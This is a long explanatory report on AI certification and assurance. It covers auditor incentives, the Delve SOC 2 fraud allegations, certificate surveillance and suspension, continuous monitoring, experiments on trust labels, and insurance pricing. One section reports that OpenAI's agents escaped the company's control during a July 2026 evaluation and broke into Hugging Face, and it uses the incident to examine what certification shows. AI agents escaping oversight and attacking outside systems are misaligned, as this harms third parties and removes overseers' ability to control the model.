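Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems were also more honest under the new one, which suggests that the main problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest people. The factories responded to the more honest reports by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate amount, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

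The earlier studies of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code, found little benefit from adding third-party certification. The Gujarat result doesn't contradict this, because the Indian factories had to meet legal limits and the regulator could use honest reports to punish those that didn't.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for anyone who wants to copy only part of the system. For instance, if auditors were paid from a pool but nobody repeated any of their measurements, they might have no reason to lie but also little reason to work hard.

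A scheme for AI could copy all of this. The scheme owner would pick Brackenfold's auditor from a list and pay the auditor from a fund that all applicants contribute to. For one applicant in ten, a different tester would rerun the tool on the same kind of applications. If the auditor had reported a gap of two percentage points between qualified men and women and the second tester found fifteen, the scheme owner would look into the discrepancy.

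This would be harder than in Gujarat for two reasons. First, management audits involve judgement, so two honest auditors may disagree about whether a risk assessment is good enough, whereas the amount of dust in a chimney can be measured. Repeat checks should therefore work best for schemes that test systems. Second, the Gujarat factories could not opt out. If a voluntary scheme assigned strict auditors, Brackenfold could switch to one that let it choose its own, unless customers such as the supermarket chain insisted on the stricter scheme. AIUC runs the tests for AIUC-1 itself, which is a step towards independent testing, although AIUC has an interest in selling insurance.

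### SOC 2 and the accusations against Delve

Software buyers in the United States ask for a SOC 2 report more often than any other certificate, though it is really an accountant's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Neither type assesses whether an AI system's answers are accurate or fair.

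SOC 2 reports are outside the accreditation chain. American states license the accountants who issue them. The accountants follow rules from their professional body, the AICPA, and have other accounting firms review their work. The audited company describes its own systems, but the auditor must independently choose the tests, examine the evidence and write the conclusions.

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software to help companies get SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 information-security certificates within days. It was valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). A founder said in January 2026 that it had more than 1,000 customers, Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports.

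In *Delve*, published in March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver (2026) accused the company Delve of faking compliance. The writer claims to have worked for one of Delve's customers and to have investigated with people from other customers. The main allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them with little or no checking. The evidence is a set of leaked draft reports, including 494 for SOC 2, of which 259 were Type II.

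| Text in the leaked drafts, according to deepdelver | Drafts that contain it |
|---|---|
| The same sentence about software that scans devices | 493 of 494 |
| The response to security incidents could not be tested, because there were none | 259 of 259 |
| Communication about staff changes could not be tested, because no important role had changed | 259 of 259 |
| Deletion of customer data could not be tested, because no customer had left | 259 of 259 |

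The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word every time. Some drafts contained test results and a final verdict before the customer had described its systems.

The last rows of the table are more suspicious than the first. If each company independently had a 90% chance of getting through the period without a change in any important role, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the combined chance would be only about 7%. The results therefore probably came from a template rather than 259 separate observations.

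But these were drafts, and a template with default answers would be harmless if auditors later examined the evidence and corrected the answers. deepdelver alleges that they did not, which the drafts alone can't prove. Someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers.

Delve denied the accusations. After an email to its customers in December 2025, its chief executive wrote to them that the claims were "falsified" and that their audit reports were still valid. He confirmed that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports. After the March article, according to Inc., the company argued that shared templates and overlapping text are normal in this business. That is a fair explanation for standard wording about an auditor's duties, but a much weaker one for identical results.

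The Tech reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, dropped it. This was a business decision, not a finding of fraud, and no regulator, court or accountants' body seems to have published a finding on the allegations so far. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be the ones liable.

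If deepdelver's account is right, some customers had reason to be suspicious. Deepdelver's company negotiated the price of a SOC 2 report down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour test by hired hackers included. Even if the whole fee had gone to the hackers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. Deepdelver admits that the company lacked the time to rewrite policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway, and that quite a few large customers never looked at the report. An easy audit suited the seller, the company being audited and, at least for a while, the buyers who needed the report only as a formality.

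### When a certified product carries malware

Also in March 2026, attackers put malware that steals passwords and other credentials into LiteLLM, open-source software that connects applications to many language models. LiteLLM was a customer of Delve and advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The attack is weak evidence for the allegations, though many people took it as confirmation.

An audit of security controls gives reasonable assurance about a past period, relies on samples, and does not guarantee that nobody will break in. Well-run companies with careful auditors still suffer attacks, because attackers can also get in through another company's software, which may be outside the audit's scope, or through a weakness no one knew about.

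Bayes' rule shows how much an attack should change a buyer's opinion of a company's audit. In a hypothetical market, 10% of companies had a bad audit. Each year 4% of them distribute malware by accident, compared with 2% of the companies that had a good audit. Among the companies that distribute malware, about 18% had a bad audit, which is nearly double the original 10%, but a good audit is still much more likely.

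Comparing the audit report with the company's records would give better evidence. If the report states that two people had to approve every software release, but the logs show that one person could publish alone throughout the period, then the auditor missed something or never looked. If the controls worked as the report describes and the attackers got around them, the audit may have been sound and the controls too weak.

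### Three ways to improve the auditors

The British government considered how to raise the quality of AI assurance in its 2025 roadmap. The industry already employed an estimated 12,500 people in the United Kingdom, but DSIT found the quality of their work unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of tools for governing AI may use metrics that could cause harm. The roadmap compares three models:

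| Model | What it would show | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register people | This auditor has the right skills | Clients can recognise qualified staff | Few suitable courses exist, and the skills are not yet defined |
| Certify processes | This method of testing for bias is sound | Different firms' results become more consistent | It is slow and costly, and could freeze methods that are still changing |
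| Accredit firms | This firm is competent and impartial | The chain and its international recognition already exist | Few standards exist to accredit against |

DSIT chose to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two options to achieve their full benefits, though UKAS's work on ISO/IEC 42001 continues. On process certification, it pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products. Approval under that scheme takes six months to a year on average, by which time an AI testing method could be out of date.

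Some certificates for individual auditors exist. When DSIT published the roadmap, it noted that none of those for AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. PECB (2026) announced that UKAS had accredited its certificates for people who audit or implement ISO/IEC 42001, with effect from 18 August 2026. ANAB has accredited similar certificates from TRECCERT. Both organisations claim to be the first in the world, each with its own accreditation body. Accreditation here means that the accreditation body has checked how the organisation examines and certifies candidates. A buyer still can't tell from the certificate how carefully its holder works when a client wants the audit done quickly.

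In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to build a profession of AI assurance. BCS, the British professional body for computing, leads it, and the members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its initial one-year term, including a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills auditors need, and guidance on what information clients should give them. The code will probably come with a professional register. techUK's *One year on*, a review of the roadmap's first year, describes the code and the skills framework as still in progress.

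The group's members know the subject, but some have a stake in the outcome. BSI sells audits and will help define what makes a good auditor. BCS had called for a register before it was chosen to lead the group. This is common when a new profession writes its rules, and including a research institute that does not sell audits may help.

### What practitioners expect from a profession

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors. They mostly agreed that auditors need technical and legal knowledge and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply it. They also disagreed about who should certify auditors. Some thought standards would make audits more consistent, while others had found that standards limit an audit to what the text mentions.

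Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying or accrediting auditors is "not a silver bullet". Some interviewees feared it might not make practice consistent enough to improve audits. The study recommends building strong professional norms alongside the formal rules and creating separate tracks for different specialisms, since someone who can audit a bank's credit model may know little about social media. Its fifteen interviews can show which problems practitioners see, but not how common those problems are. People who work in a field may also be inclined to favour turning it into a profession.

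The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to drive the change more than the profession's own efforts. The Delve case gives some reason to agree. Accountancy already has licences, a code of ethics and independence rules, yet if the allegations are true, licensed firms still signed reports they had not checked. A register of AI auditors would let the supermarket chain see that Brackenfold's auditor is qualified, but Brackenfold would still choose and pay that auditor. Neither the roadmap's three models nor the consortium's list of tasks includes the random assignment, pooled fees and repeat checks that worked in Gujarat.

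## After the certificate: model changes, incidents and withdrawal

An auditor can assess a company or a system only as it is at the time of the audit. That is usually enough for a kettle, because the factory makes nearly identical copies of the one a laboratory tested. But Brackenfold, the fictional maker of a CV-ranking tool, might release a new version every week. Its engineers may retrain the model, reword the instructions it gets with each CV or connect it to a new database. If the tool runs on another company's language model, that company may replace the model. The results can also get worse when nobody has changed the software. For example, once most applicants write their CVs with AI, the tool has to rank documents unlike any in the original test.

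### From one version to the next

A certificate for version 4 is evidence about version 5 only to the extent that the two behave alike. Some invented figures show how quickly this evidence can weaken. Seeing the certificate raised the supermarket chain's estimate of the chance that the tool is sound from 40% to 68%. Suppose each weekly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, and nobody notices or repairs these faults. The chance that 26 updates introduce none is 0.98^26, or about 59%. After six months, the chance that the tool is sound is therefore 59% of 68%, which is back to about 40%, although the certificate has not expired.

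If Brackenfold tests every update and catches nine in ten faults before release, the risk per update falls to 0.2%. After six months, the chance that the tool is sound is still about 64%. The chain should therefore ask how Brackenfold tests its updates as well as when it got the certificate.

### What companies must report between audits

For ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, the rules for keeping a certificate come mainly from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which NABCB reproduces in its form for certification bodies. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit within 12 months of its decision to certify and at least once every calendar year, then a renewal audit in the third year. Each surveillance audit must cover complaints, earlier nonconformities, the company's internal audits and any changes, but not necessarily the whole management system. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the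 certification body to adapt its surveillance to the client's AI risks. The body could therefore justify visiting Brackenfold more often than a company whose AI only sorts invoices.

Between visits, the certification body depends largely on what the client reports. The client must tell it "without delay" about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The listed examples include new owners, changes in key staff and major changes to processes, but not new models or incidents. The list is not exhaustive, so a serious incident could still count, but the client first decides whether it does.

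A certification body can fill some of this gap by contract. The *Service Terms* (2026) of UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, require customers to report material changes before deploying them, including changes to models, training data, intended purpose and outside providers. UL Solutions alone decides whether a change requires another assessment or a suspension, and a customer that fails to report one loses the certificate. The terms do not list incidents among the things customers must report, though the company's separate programme requirements may require more.

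The customer pays separately for surveillance, and also pays for any extra assessment a change requires. Reporting a change can therefore lead to a bill or a suspension, while not reporting it has neither consequence unless UL Solutions finds out. The terms allow unannounced inspections, which make discovery more likely. Brackenfold could also technically comply with the rule by splitting one large change into ten small ones, none of which looks material.

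AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents, has a shorter cycle. Agents are tested every quarter. According to Sensiba, one of its auditors, the standard itself also changes every quarter, partly in response to real incidents, so AIUC can cover a new kind of attack within months. But two agents with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which version of the standard each one met.

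| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | Know Center seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid for | Usually three years | 12 months | 24 months |
| Checks in between | Yearly surveillance audit | Technical tests every quarter | The company's own monitoring |
| What the company must report | Matters that may affect conformity; some certifiers ask for more | Unclear | That it is still monitoring, but not the results |
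| Who can suspend or revoke it | The certification body | Unclear | Know Center |
| What the public can see | Status on request; sometimes an online entry | Version and date, for agents in a public registry | A web page for each seal |

The entries for AIUC-1 are unclear because its auditors and certified companies describe the tests in detail but do not say what happens when an agent fails one after certification.

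### Suspensions that nobody sees

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body must suspend a certificate if the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses the regular audits. The client can also ask for a suspension. The certificate is invalid during the suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the client doesn't solve the problem in time, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. So Brackenfold could lose certification for its CV-ranking tool and keep it for a chatbot. It would have to correct its advertising, but a customer who remembered only that Brackenfold was certified might not notice the change.

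Outsiders can start this process by complaining. The certification body must then consider whether the client's management system works, and it may audit the client at short notice or unannounced.

The rules on publicity are much weaker. A certification body must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, with exceptions for reasons such as security, but it doesn't have to announce a suspension. Some publish more than they must. For example, an entry in BSI's online directory for an information-security certificate gives its number, scope, start date and expiry date. These details help a buyer recognise a forgery, but they don't show what the last surveillance audit found.

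The AIUC-1 registry has a similar limitation. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) shows that the software company UiPath gained or renewed its certificate on 26 February 2026, under version 1.0 of the standard. Six months later, the entry still gave only that date, so a buyer could not tell from it whether UiPath's agents had passed any quarterly tests since February.

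No suspension or withdrawal of an AI certificate or seal seems to have been made public. One industry estimate is that about 350 organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If certification bodies suspended 1% of these a year, there would be three or four suspensions annually, and the chance of a year with none would be about 3%. Suspensions may be rarer than that, especially since many certificates are too new to have gone through a surveillance audit. They may also happen without being made public.

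### The OpenAI break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. After an event like this, a customer might expect a certification body to act.

The list of certified products that OpenAI updated in late July omits ISO/IEC 42001, but OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page still displayed an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge in October. The omission is hardly evidence of a withdrawal, because the list also omits ISO 27017 and 27018, which OpenAI names on its trust portal.

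OpenAI says its certificate covers the AI models and products it offers to consumers and businesses, and that it counts as both a producer and a provider of AI. It is unclear whether this includes research systems. An unreleased model in a test is not yet a product for consumers or businesses, but ISO and IEC define an AI producer as an organisation that designs, develops, tests and deploys AI products or services, and evaluating a model is part of developing it. The certificate and the statement of applicability should be more precise, but OpenAI's description names no certification body and does not mention research. Microsoft's customers can check the scope more easily, because they can read the certificate and the audit report for two named Copilot products.

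The auditors had reason to consider the evaluation systems even if they were outside the scope. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification body to check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The client's risk assessment must also cover links to systems outside the scope, such as shared computers. If OpenAI tested its models on infrastructure that its products also used, the auditors should have asked how a failure in either could affect the other.

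Nothing public shows whether the certification body acted. It must keep information about a client confidential unless the client agrees or the law requires disclosure. The badge was still there in October, but the certification body could have looked into the incident and been satisfied, still been looking into it, or not been told. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company decides whether to report an incident to the authorities, but does not mention a certification body. The public response came from California's attorney general, who opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

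OpenAI's response to the incident may have been easier to classify under the rules than the incident itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November the company had strengthened its safeguards for training, testing and releasing its most capable models, and was monitoring most internal uses. If those activities are in scope, these look like major changes to its processes, which a certified company must report.

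The break-in shows that OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no assurance that the company can keep its agents under control. It does not show that OpenAI failed to meet the standard, because a company can assess and treat its risks, as the standard requires, and still misjudge one.

As with the malware in LiteLLM, an outsider would need the company's own records to judge the audit. Those records would have to show what OpenAI's risk assessment included before July about agents leaving a test environment, which safeguards the company chose and whether anyone had tried to defeat them. If the assessment omitted the risk and the auditors accepted this for systems within the scope, the audit was poor.

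### Continuous assurance

Continuous assurance means checking a system frequently, or all the time, instead of on fixed dates. The main benefit is that faults last less time. Suppose an update at a random moment makes Brackenfold's tool reject 50 qualified women a week, and the next check is certain to detect this. With yearly checks, the fault lasts 26 weeks on average, and the tool rejects 1,300 women in that time. With quarterly checks the average is 325 women, and with weekly checks it is 25.

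The mildest version keeps human auditors but schedules their audits according to risk. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tell auditors to ask whether a model's risk profile determines how often and how thoroughly the company audits it. They also say audits should cover training, validation, deployment and updates, which would make it harder to leave out systems that customers never see. UL Solutions can already schedule surveillance more than once a year because of risk or material changes. This is cheaper than monitoring every release, but someone still has to recognise a risky change.

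A more ambitious version runs an automatic test on each release and sends the results to the certification body. The Zurich researchers built software that could do the testing. The proposal for auditing frontier AI companies goes further, with continuous verification that could catch a company actively trying to deceive.

Frequent tests also produce false alarms. Suppose Brackenfold tests its tool every week on 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women, all of them new applicants, and the tool normally puts forward about 77% of each group. The software raises an alarm if the gap between men and women is larger than a set limit:

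| Alarm limit (invented) | False alarms when there is no real gap | Average wait for an alarm when the real gap is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 points | 2.6 a year | 1.4 weeks |
| 8.2 points | One in about 19 years | 5 weeks |

Even the second setting finds the problem, on average, a little sooner than a quarterly check would. But a company that monitors ten measures with settings as sensitive as the first would get a false alarm every two weeks, and its staff might soon stop investigating alarms.

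The data may cost more than the test itself, because software can run the test in minutes but people have to decide which applicants were qualified. If the shares of qualified men and women are the same as in its earlier test, Brackenfold would need about 2,800 new applications a week. At three minutes each, recruiters would spend 140 hours a week on them, or about four full-time jobs. Brackenfold could reuse old applications instead, but its developers might gradually adapt the tool to them. It could also let another AI system judge who is qualified, but the test would then measure only how far the two systems agree.

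Some certification bodies may also want to use software to cut their own costs. UKAS's *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025) reminds them to tell UKAS when they adopt AI, so that it can decide whether to assess the change. People should be able to challenge AI-driven decisions that may harm them. This would matter to Brackenfold if software suspended its certificate overnight because of a false alarm.

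Continuous checks can also make it harder to separate auditing a company from working for it. If a certification body supplied the monitoring system that Brackenfold relied on to find its own faults, it would come close to doing a client's internal audits, which ISO/IEC 42006 forbids. The certification body could avoid this by receiving the data from a system that Brackenfold or another company runs, but it would then have to check that the data were complete.

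Automatic tests also measure only what they were designed to measure. If the supermarket's managers began using the CV-ranking tool to decide which employees to dismiss, a weekly test on job applications would still produce good results. An auditor might learn of the new use from a ten-minute talk with a manager. A certification body that moves to weekly automatic tests would therefore still need to send auditors on a regular schedule and whenever the tool gets a new use.

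## How users, buyers and insurers respond

A mark can raise trust without helping anyone choose. Suppose half of the people who see a CV-ranking tool would be willing to use it, whether or not it is sound. Two kinds of mark could change this in different ways:

| Invented figures | Would use a sound tool | Would use an unsound tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both tools display a mark | 60% | 60% | 60% |
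| Only the sound tool displays a mark, and people look for it | 60% | 40% | 50% |

In the second row, people become more willing to use both tools but no better at telling the good one from the bad one. In the third row, average willingness stays the same, but some people move from the bad tool to the good one. An experiment that measured only average trust would find an effect in the second row and none in the third. Several experiments on AI labels have measured trust in hypothetical systems, so they can show whether a label persuades people but not whether what it leads them to believe is true.

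### Does a mark raise trust?

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, the Swiss seal for digital services, and rated the same two systems again as if both had earned it.

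| Average rating out of 100 | Without the label | With the label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

The margin of error on the first change is about two points, so chance can't explain it, but the survey's design may explain part of it. The same people rated the same systems before and after reading about a label, so they could guess what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. The label's owner, the Swiss Digital Initiative, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, although independent researchers designed and analysed it.

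The effect was largest in hiring, which is Brackenfold's business. Among the 66 people who chose hiring, willingness to use the AI rose from 36 to 64 (these figures appear to be medians).

The researchers had also interviewed 12 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most liked the label, but they wanted to know who awarded it, and some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to blind trust. Eleven of the 12 thought the heading "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two thought the same of "fair user interaction", the heading that would matter most to a rejected job applicant.

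*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted assurance through mathematical verification, although they understood seals for it least.

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of repeated ratings by giving each person only one version. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest for them. It randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers: software without any mark, software with a certificate from TÜV (a well-known German testing organisation), software with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human.

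| Adviser | Participants | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software without a mark | 129 | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified software | 130 | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically verified software | 133 | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 128 | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor the amount invested differed significantly between the three kinds of software. Tausch and colleagues still see strong hints that verification affects behaviour, because the median investment was €15,000 higher. This seems to overstate the evidence, since people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, and the median can jump when only a few of them change their minds. The averages for verified and unmarked software differ by about €4,300, with a margin of error of roughly €7,600 either way, so the result is compatible with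 no effect or a fairly large one.

The participants felt they understood the verified software better than the unmarked version (3.30 against 2.95 out of 5). They had read only a few lines about it, so this rating probably reflects confidence more than knowledge.

### Who stands behind the mark

Who issues a seal may affect whether people trust it. *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, by Blösser and Weihrauch, reports an online experiment on which organisations consumers would approve of as certifiers of AI in four areas of decision-making. Consumers approved of government most, followed by non-profit organisations and then companies. In the Swiss survey, 49% of answers to a similar question named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

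Private bodies issue most AI certificates, and the applicant pays them. Consumers may not notice who issued a certificate or who paid for it, and those who approve of a certifier in principle may still not trust a system it has certified. Governments may lack the staff to certify AI themselves. Blösser and Weihrauch reviewed 16 publications on who should certify AI and found that many favour government, while others prefer commercial auditors for their existing expertise.

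People who work with AI are also divided. For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 of them, mostly developers, engineers and managers, and showed them labels modelled on the EU's energy label. These used colours to grade an image-recognition model on its accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness. Many interviewees wanted a central, independent authority to issue such labels but struggled to say which one. Nearly half worried that an authority might not be objective, for example because a company bribed or tricked it. Some liked the idea of running the rating software themselves.

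The interviewees thought the labels would save time, but they sometimes misread them. One person took "robustness" to mean that the model rarely makes things up, when it meant that small changes to an image don't alter the answer. Others couldn't see how the separate grades added up to the overall one. When the interviewees described their needs at the start, they mostly mentioned how well a system performs, but after seeing the label they brought up energy use as often as accuracy. The owner of a label can therefore influence buyers' priorities by choosing what to put on it. The interviewees were 16 volunteers, five of whom had worked with one of the researchers, so the study is better evidence of how labels can go wrong than of how often they do.

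### The trust threshold

Research on websites offers one explanation for the mixed results. In *Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point*, Adam, Niehage and colleagues (2020) found that a seal made a website seem significantly more trustworthy only if the site's initial trustworthiness was below a certain level. Adam, Lins and colleagues later found that certification did not make visitors more likely to register on sites above this level either.

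If the same is true of AI, a seal does little for a famous company and much more for an unknown one like Brackenfold. Public trust is low enough that a seal could raise it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But if seals help most where trust is lacking, untrustworthy companies would have the strongest reason to apply, as happened with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

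The Swiss survey partly fits this idea, since ratings rose more for high-stakes uses, where trust was lower at first. But ratings also rose for low-stakes uses, where they started at 67 out of 100, and higher ratings have less room to rise. The robo-adviser study fits less well, because the certificate made no difference even though participants had only moderate trust in the software without a certificate.

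Researchers also disagree about what the threshold is. Adam and colleagues describe a seal as working at any level of trust below it, while Fischer and colleagues describe labels as most effective for moderately trustworthy systems and weak at both extremes. These accounts make opposite predictions about a system that people deeply distrust. An experiment could settle this by putting the same label on systems with, say, five different levels of initial trust. Until then, the threshold is too convenient an explanation, because any researcher who finds no effect can say afterwards that trust was already high enough.

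Simpler differences between the studies may matter as much. The Swiss participants read about the label's criteria and then gave a second rating, which made the label hard to ignore. The German participants read that the TÜV certificate showed the software met the necessary standards but did not ensure that it worked correctly. That description fits many certificates, but the caveat may have cancelled out most of the certificate's benefit. No participant in either study could lose money.

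### When the certified system fails

After the investment decision, Tausch and colleagues told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This news had far more influence than any mark. People rated the successful advisers' dependability at 4.91 out of 7 and the unsuccessful ones' at 3.42, although they had read that the market was partly responsible. The researchers varied the adviser's results, not its quality, and a sound adviser can lose money in a bad market, so some participants may have drawn the wrong conclusion.

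A later study led by Magdalena Wischnewski, *Certified But Imperfect*, did vary how well the system worked. It investigated how certification interacts with actual performance, according to RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where she works. The figures here are second-hand, from OwnYourAI's summary for businesses, also titled *Certified But Imperfect*. The study had 644 people use an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was either certified or not, and either reliable or not.

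Before using a system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. Afterwards, reliability was the strongest influence on trust, and the certificate had only an indirect effect. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, so they trusted it less. According to RC Trust, the certificates raised expectations beyond what certification can guarantee.

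OwnYourAI also reports that certificates led people to follow correct advice more often, especially from unreliable systems. Good users also reject wrong advice, and the summary mentions no improvement in that. In an invented example, an unreliable tool gives correct advice in 60 of 100 cases. Someone who follows 70% of its advice, without being able to tell good from bad, follows 42 correct and 28 wrong recommendations. If a certificate raises this to 80%, the person follows 48 correct recommendations but also 32 wrong ones.

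The certificate in this experiment gave no clue to reliability, because good and bad systems could both have it. The study therefore shows how people react to a misleading certificate, but it doesn't test whether an honest one helps them choose. The earlier experiment with "lemons" comes closer, because its accuracy labels usually helped people pick better systems, but no auditor had awarded those labels. Nobody seems to have tested whether a certificate based on a real audit leads people to use good systems more and bad ones less.

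The participants in the experiment also saw within minutes how good the system was. The supermarket chain doesn't find out whether it was right to reject an applicant, so the higher trust and lower vigilance that faded in the experiment could last for years at the chain.

### How an audit report became a condition of sale

Professional buyers, unlike survey participants, can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier produces a document. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that this is how SOC 2, the accountant's report on security controls, became effectively mandatory. Large companies began to require it when choosing suppliers, and the demand spread along supply chains without any law. They give no figures, but their account is plausible.

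Suppose Brackenfold negotiates with 30 large customers a year and earns £20,000 from each contract, while an audit costs £50,000. The audit is not worth buying if only one customer insists on a report, but it is if three do. Brackenfold can then show the same report to the other 27 instead of answering a separate questionnaire from each, and those customers get used to asking for one. Brackenfold also has a reason to ask its own suppliers, such as the company that stores its data, for reports, so demand can spread even if nobody reads the reports carefully.

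The evidence that AI certificates are going the same way is indirect. Microsoft, Google and Amazon publicise their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, presumably because they expect customers to care. But an estimated 350 organisations worldwide are certified, far fewer than the 1,000 customers that Delve alone claimed for its help with security audits. A supplier's announcement doesn't show that any buyer would have refused to buy without the certificate. Better evidence would be the share of tenders that require one, or the number of contracts that suppliers lost because they didn't have one. Public tenders would be a good place to start, since governments often publish them.

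AI certificates may also spread more slowly because buyers need different things from them. Most customers have roughly the same question about security, whether their data is safe, so one report can satisfy them all. The supermarket chain wants to know whether the tool ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs fairly, and a hospital would have a different question about its own AI. A general certificate covers neither question, and a specific one is useful to fewer customers.

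Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who argue for more certification, accept that buyers may not care enough about it, since many decide on price, convenience, speed or brand. They propose building certificates into purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance prices, but that depends on buyers, investors and insurers deciding that certificates are worth asking for.

### Ten instruments and one strong signal

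In the same paper, from July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten governance instruments, including laws, standards, labels and companies' own toolkits. They rated each as strong, partial or none on several aspects. The text mentions eight aspects, but the table of results has seven:

| Aspect | Strong | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on people | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Measurement | 7 | 3 | 0 |
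| Assurance | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Coverage of the life cycle | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Market signal | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Credibility | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Legitimacy with those affected | 1 | 7 | 2 |

One paper concludes that existing instruments are strong on process and risk management but give buyers almost no way to tell suppliers apart. Its praise for process rests mainly on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act and a risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute. The paper proposes a new kind of certification to fill the gap, so the low scores it gives existing instruments for market signals suit its argument. A separate annex gives the reasons for each score, and two of the scores can be compared with other evidence.

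The score of "none" for ISO/IEC 42001's market signal seems too harsh. Suppliers advertise their certificates, and customers can look some of them up. The signal is weak, because a certificate shows little about how well a product works, but it does exist. The score also seems inconsistent with the "partial" given to Canada's impact assessment, which government departments fill in themselves.

The Digital Trust Label got the only "strong" rating. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call it a recognised mark with documented value in procurement. The Swiss survey tested this label and gives that claim some support, since the label raised participants' trust. But the researchers had to introduce the label to participants first, so the survey doesn't show whether people recognise it in a shop or a tender. Only 55% agreed that it addressed their concerns about AI. The survey also included no professional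 buyers, so it can't confirm the label's value in procurement.

"Partial" would be a fairer score for both. The market-signal row would then have no scores of "strong", five of "partial" and five of "none". The paper's main conclusion would still hold, but the consumer label would no longer stand out from the management standard.

### What an insurer would need to know

Insurers have more reason than most buyers to check whether a certificate is reliable, because they pay the claims if it isn't. ElevenLabs got an insurance policy with its AIUC-1 certificate, which shows that insurers have begun to use AI certificates, but not that they generally require them or charge certified companies less. Papakonstantinou and colleagues mention insurance pricing only as something that certificates ought to influence.

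To set a price, an insurer has to estimate the expected loss:

Expected yearly loss = conversations per year × failure rate × share of failures that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

Certification tests mainly help an insurer estimate how often an agent fails. Suppose an agent has a million conversations a year and has passed 5,000 representative tests without a failure, so its failure rate is probably between 0 and 0.06%. If one failure in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs £2,000, the expected loss is between £0 and £12,000 a year. If one failure in ten leads to a claim, the upper figure rises to £120,000. The insurer has to use past claims to estimate how many failures lead to a claim, because testing the agent can't show this, and there are few years of claims for AI agents.

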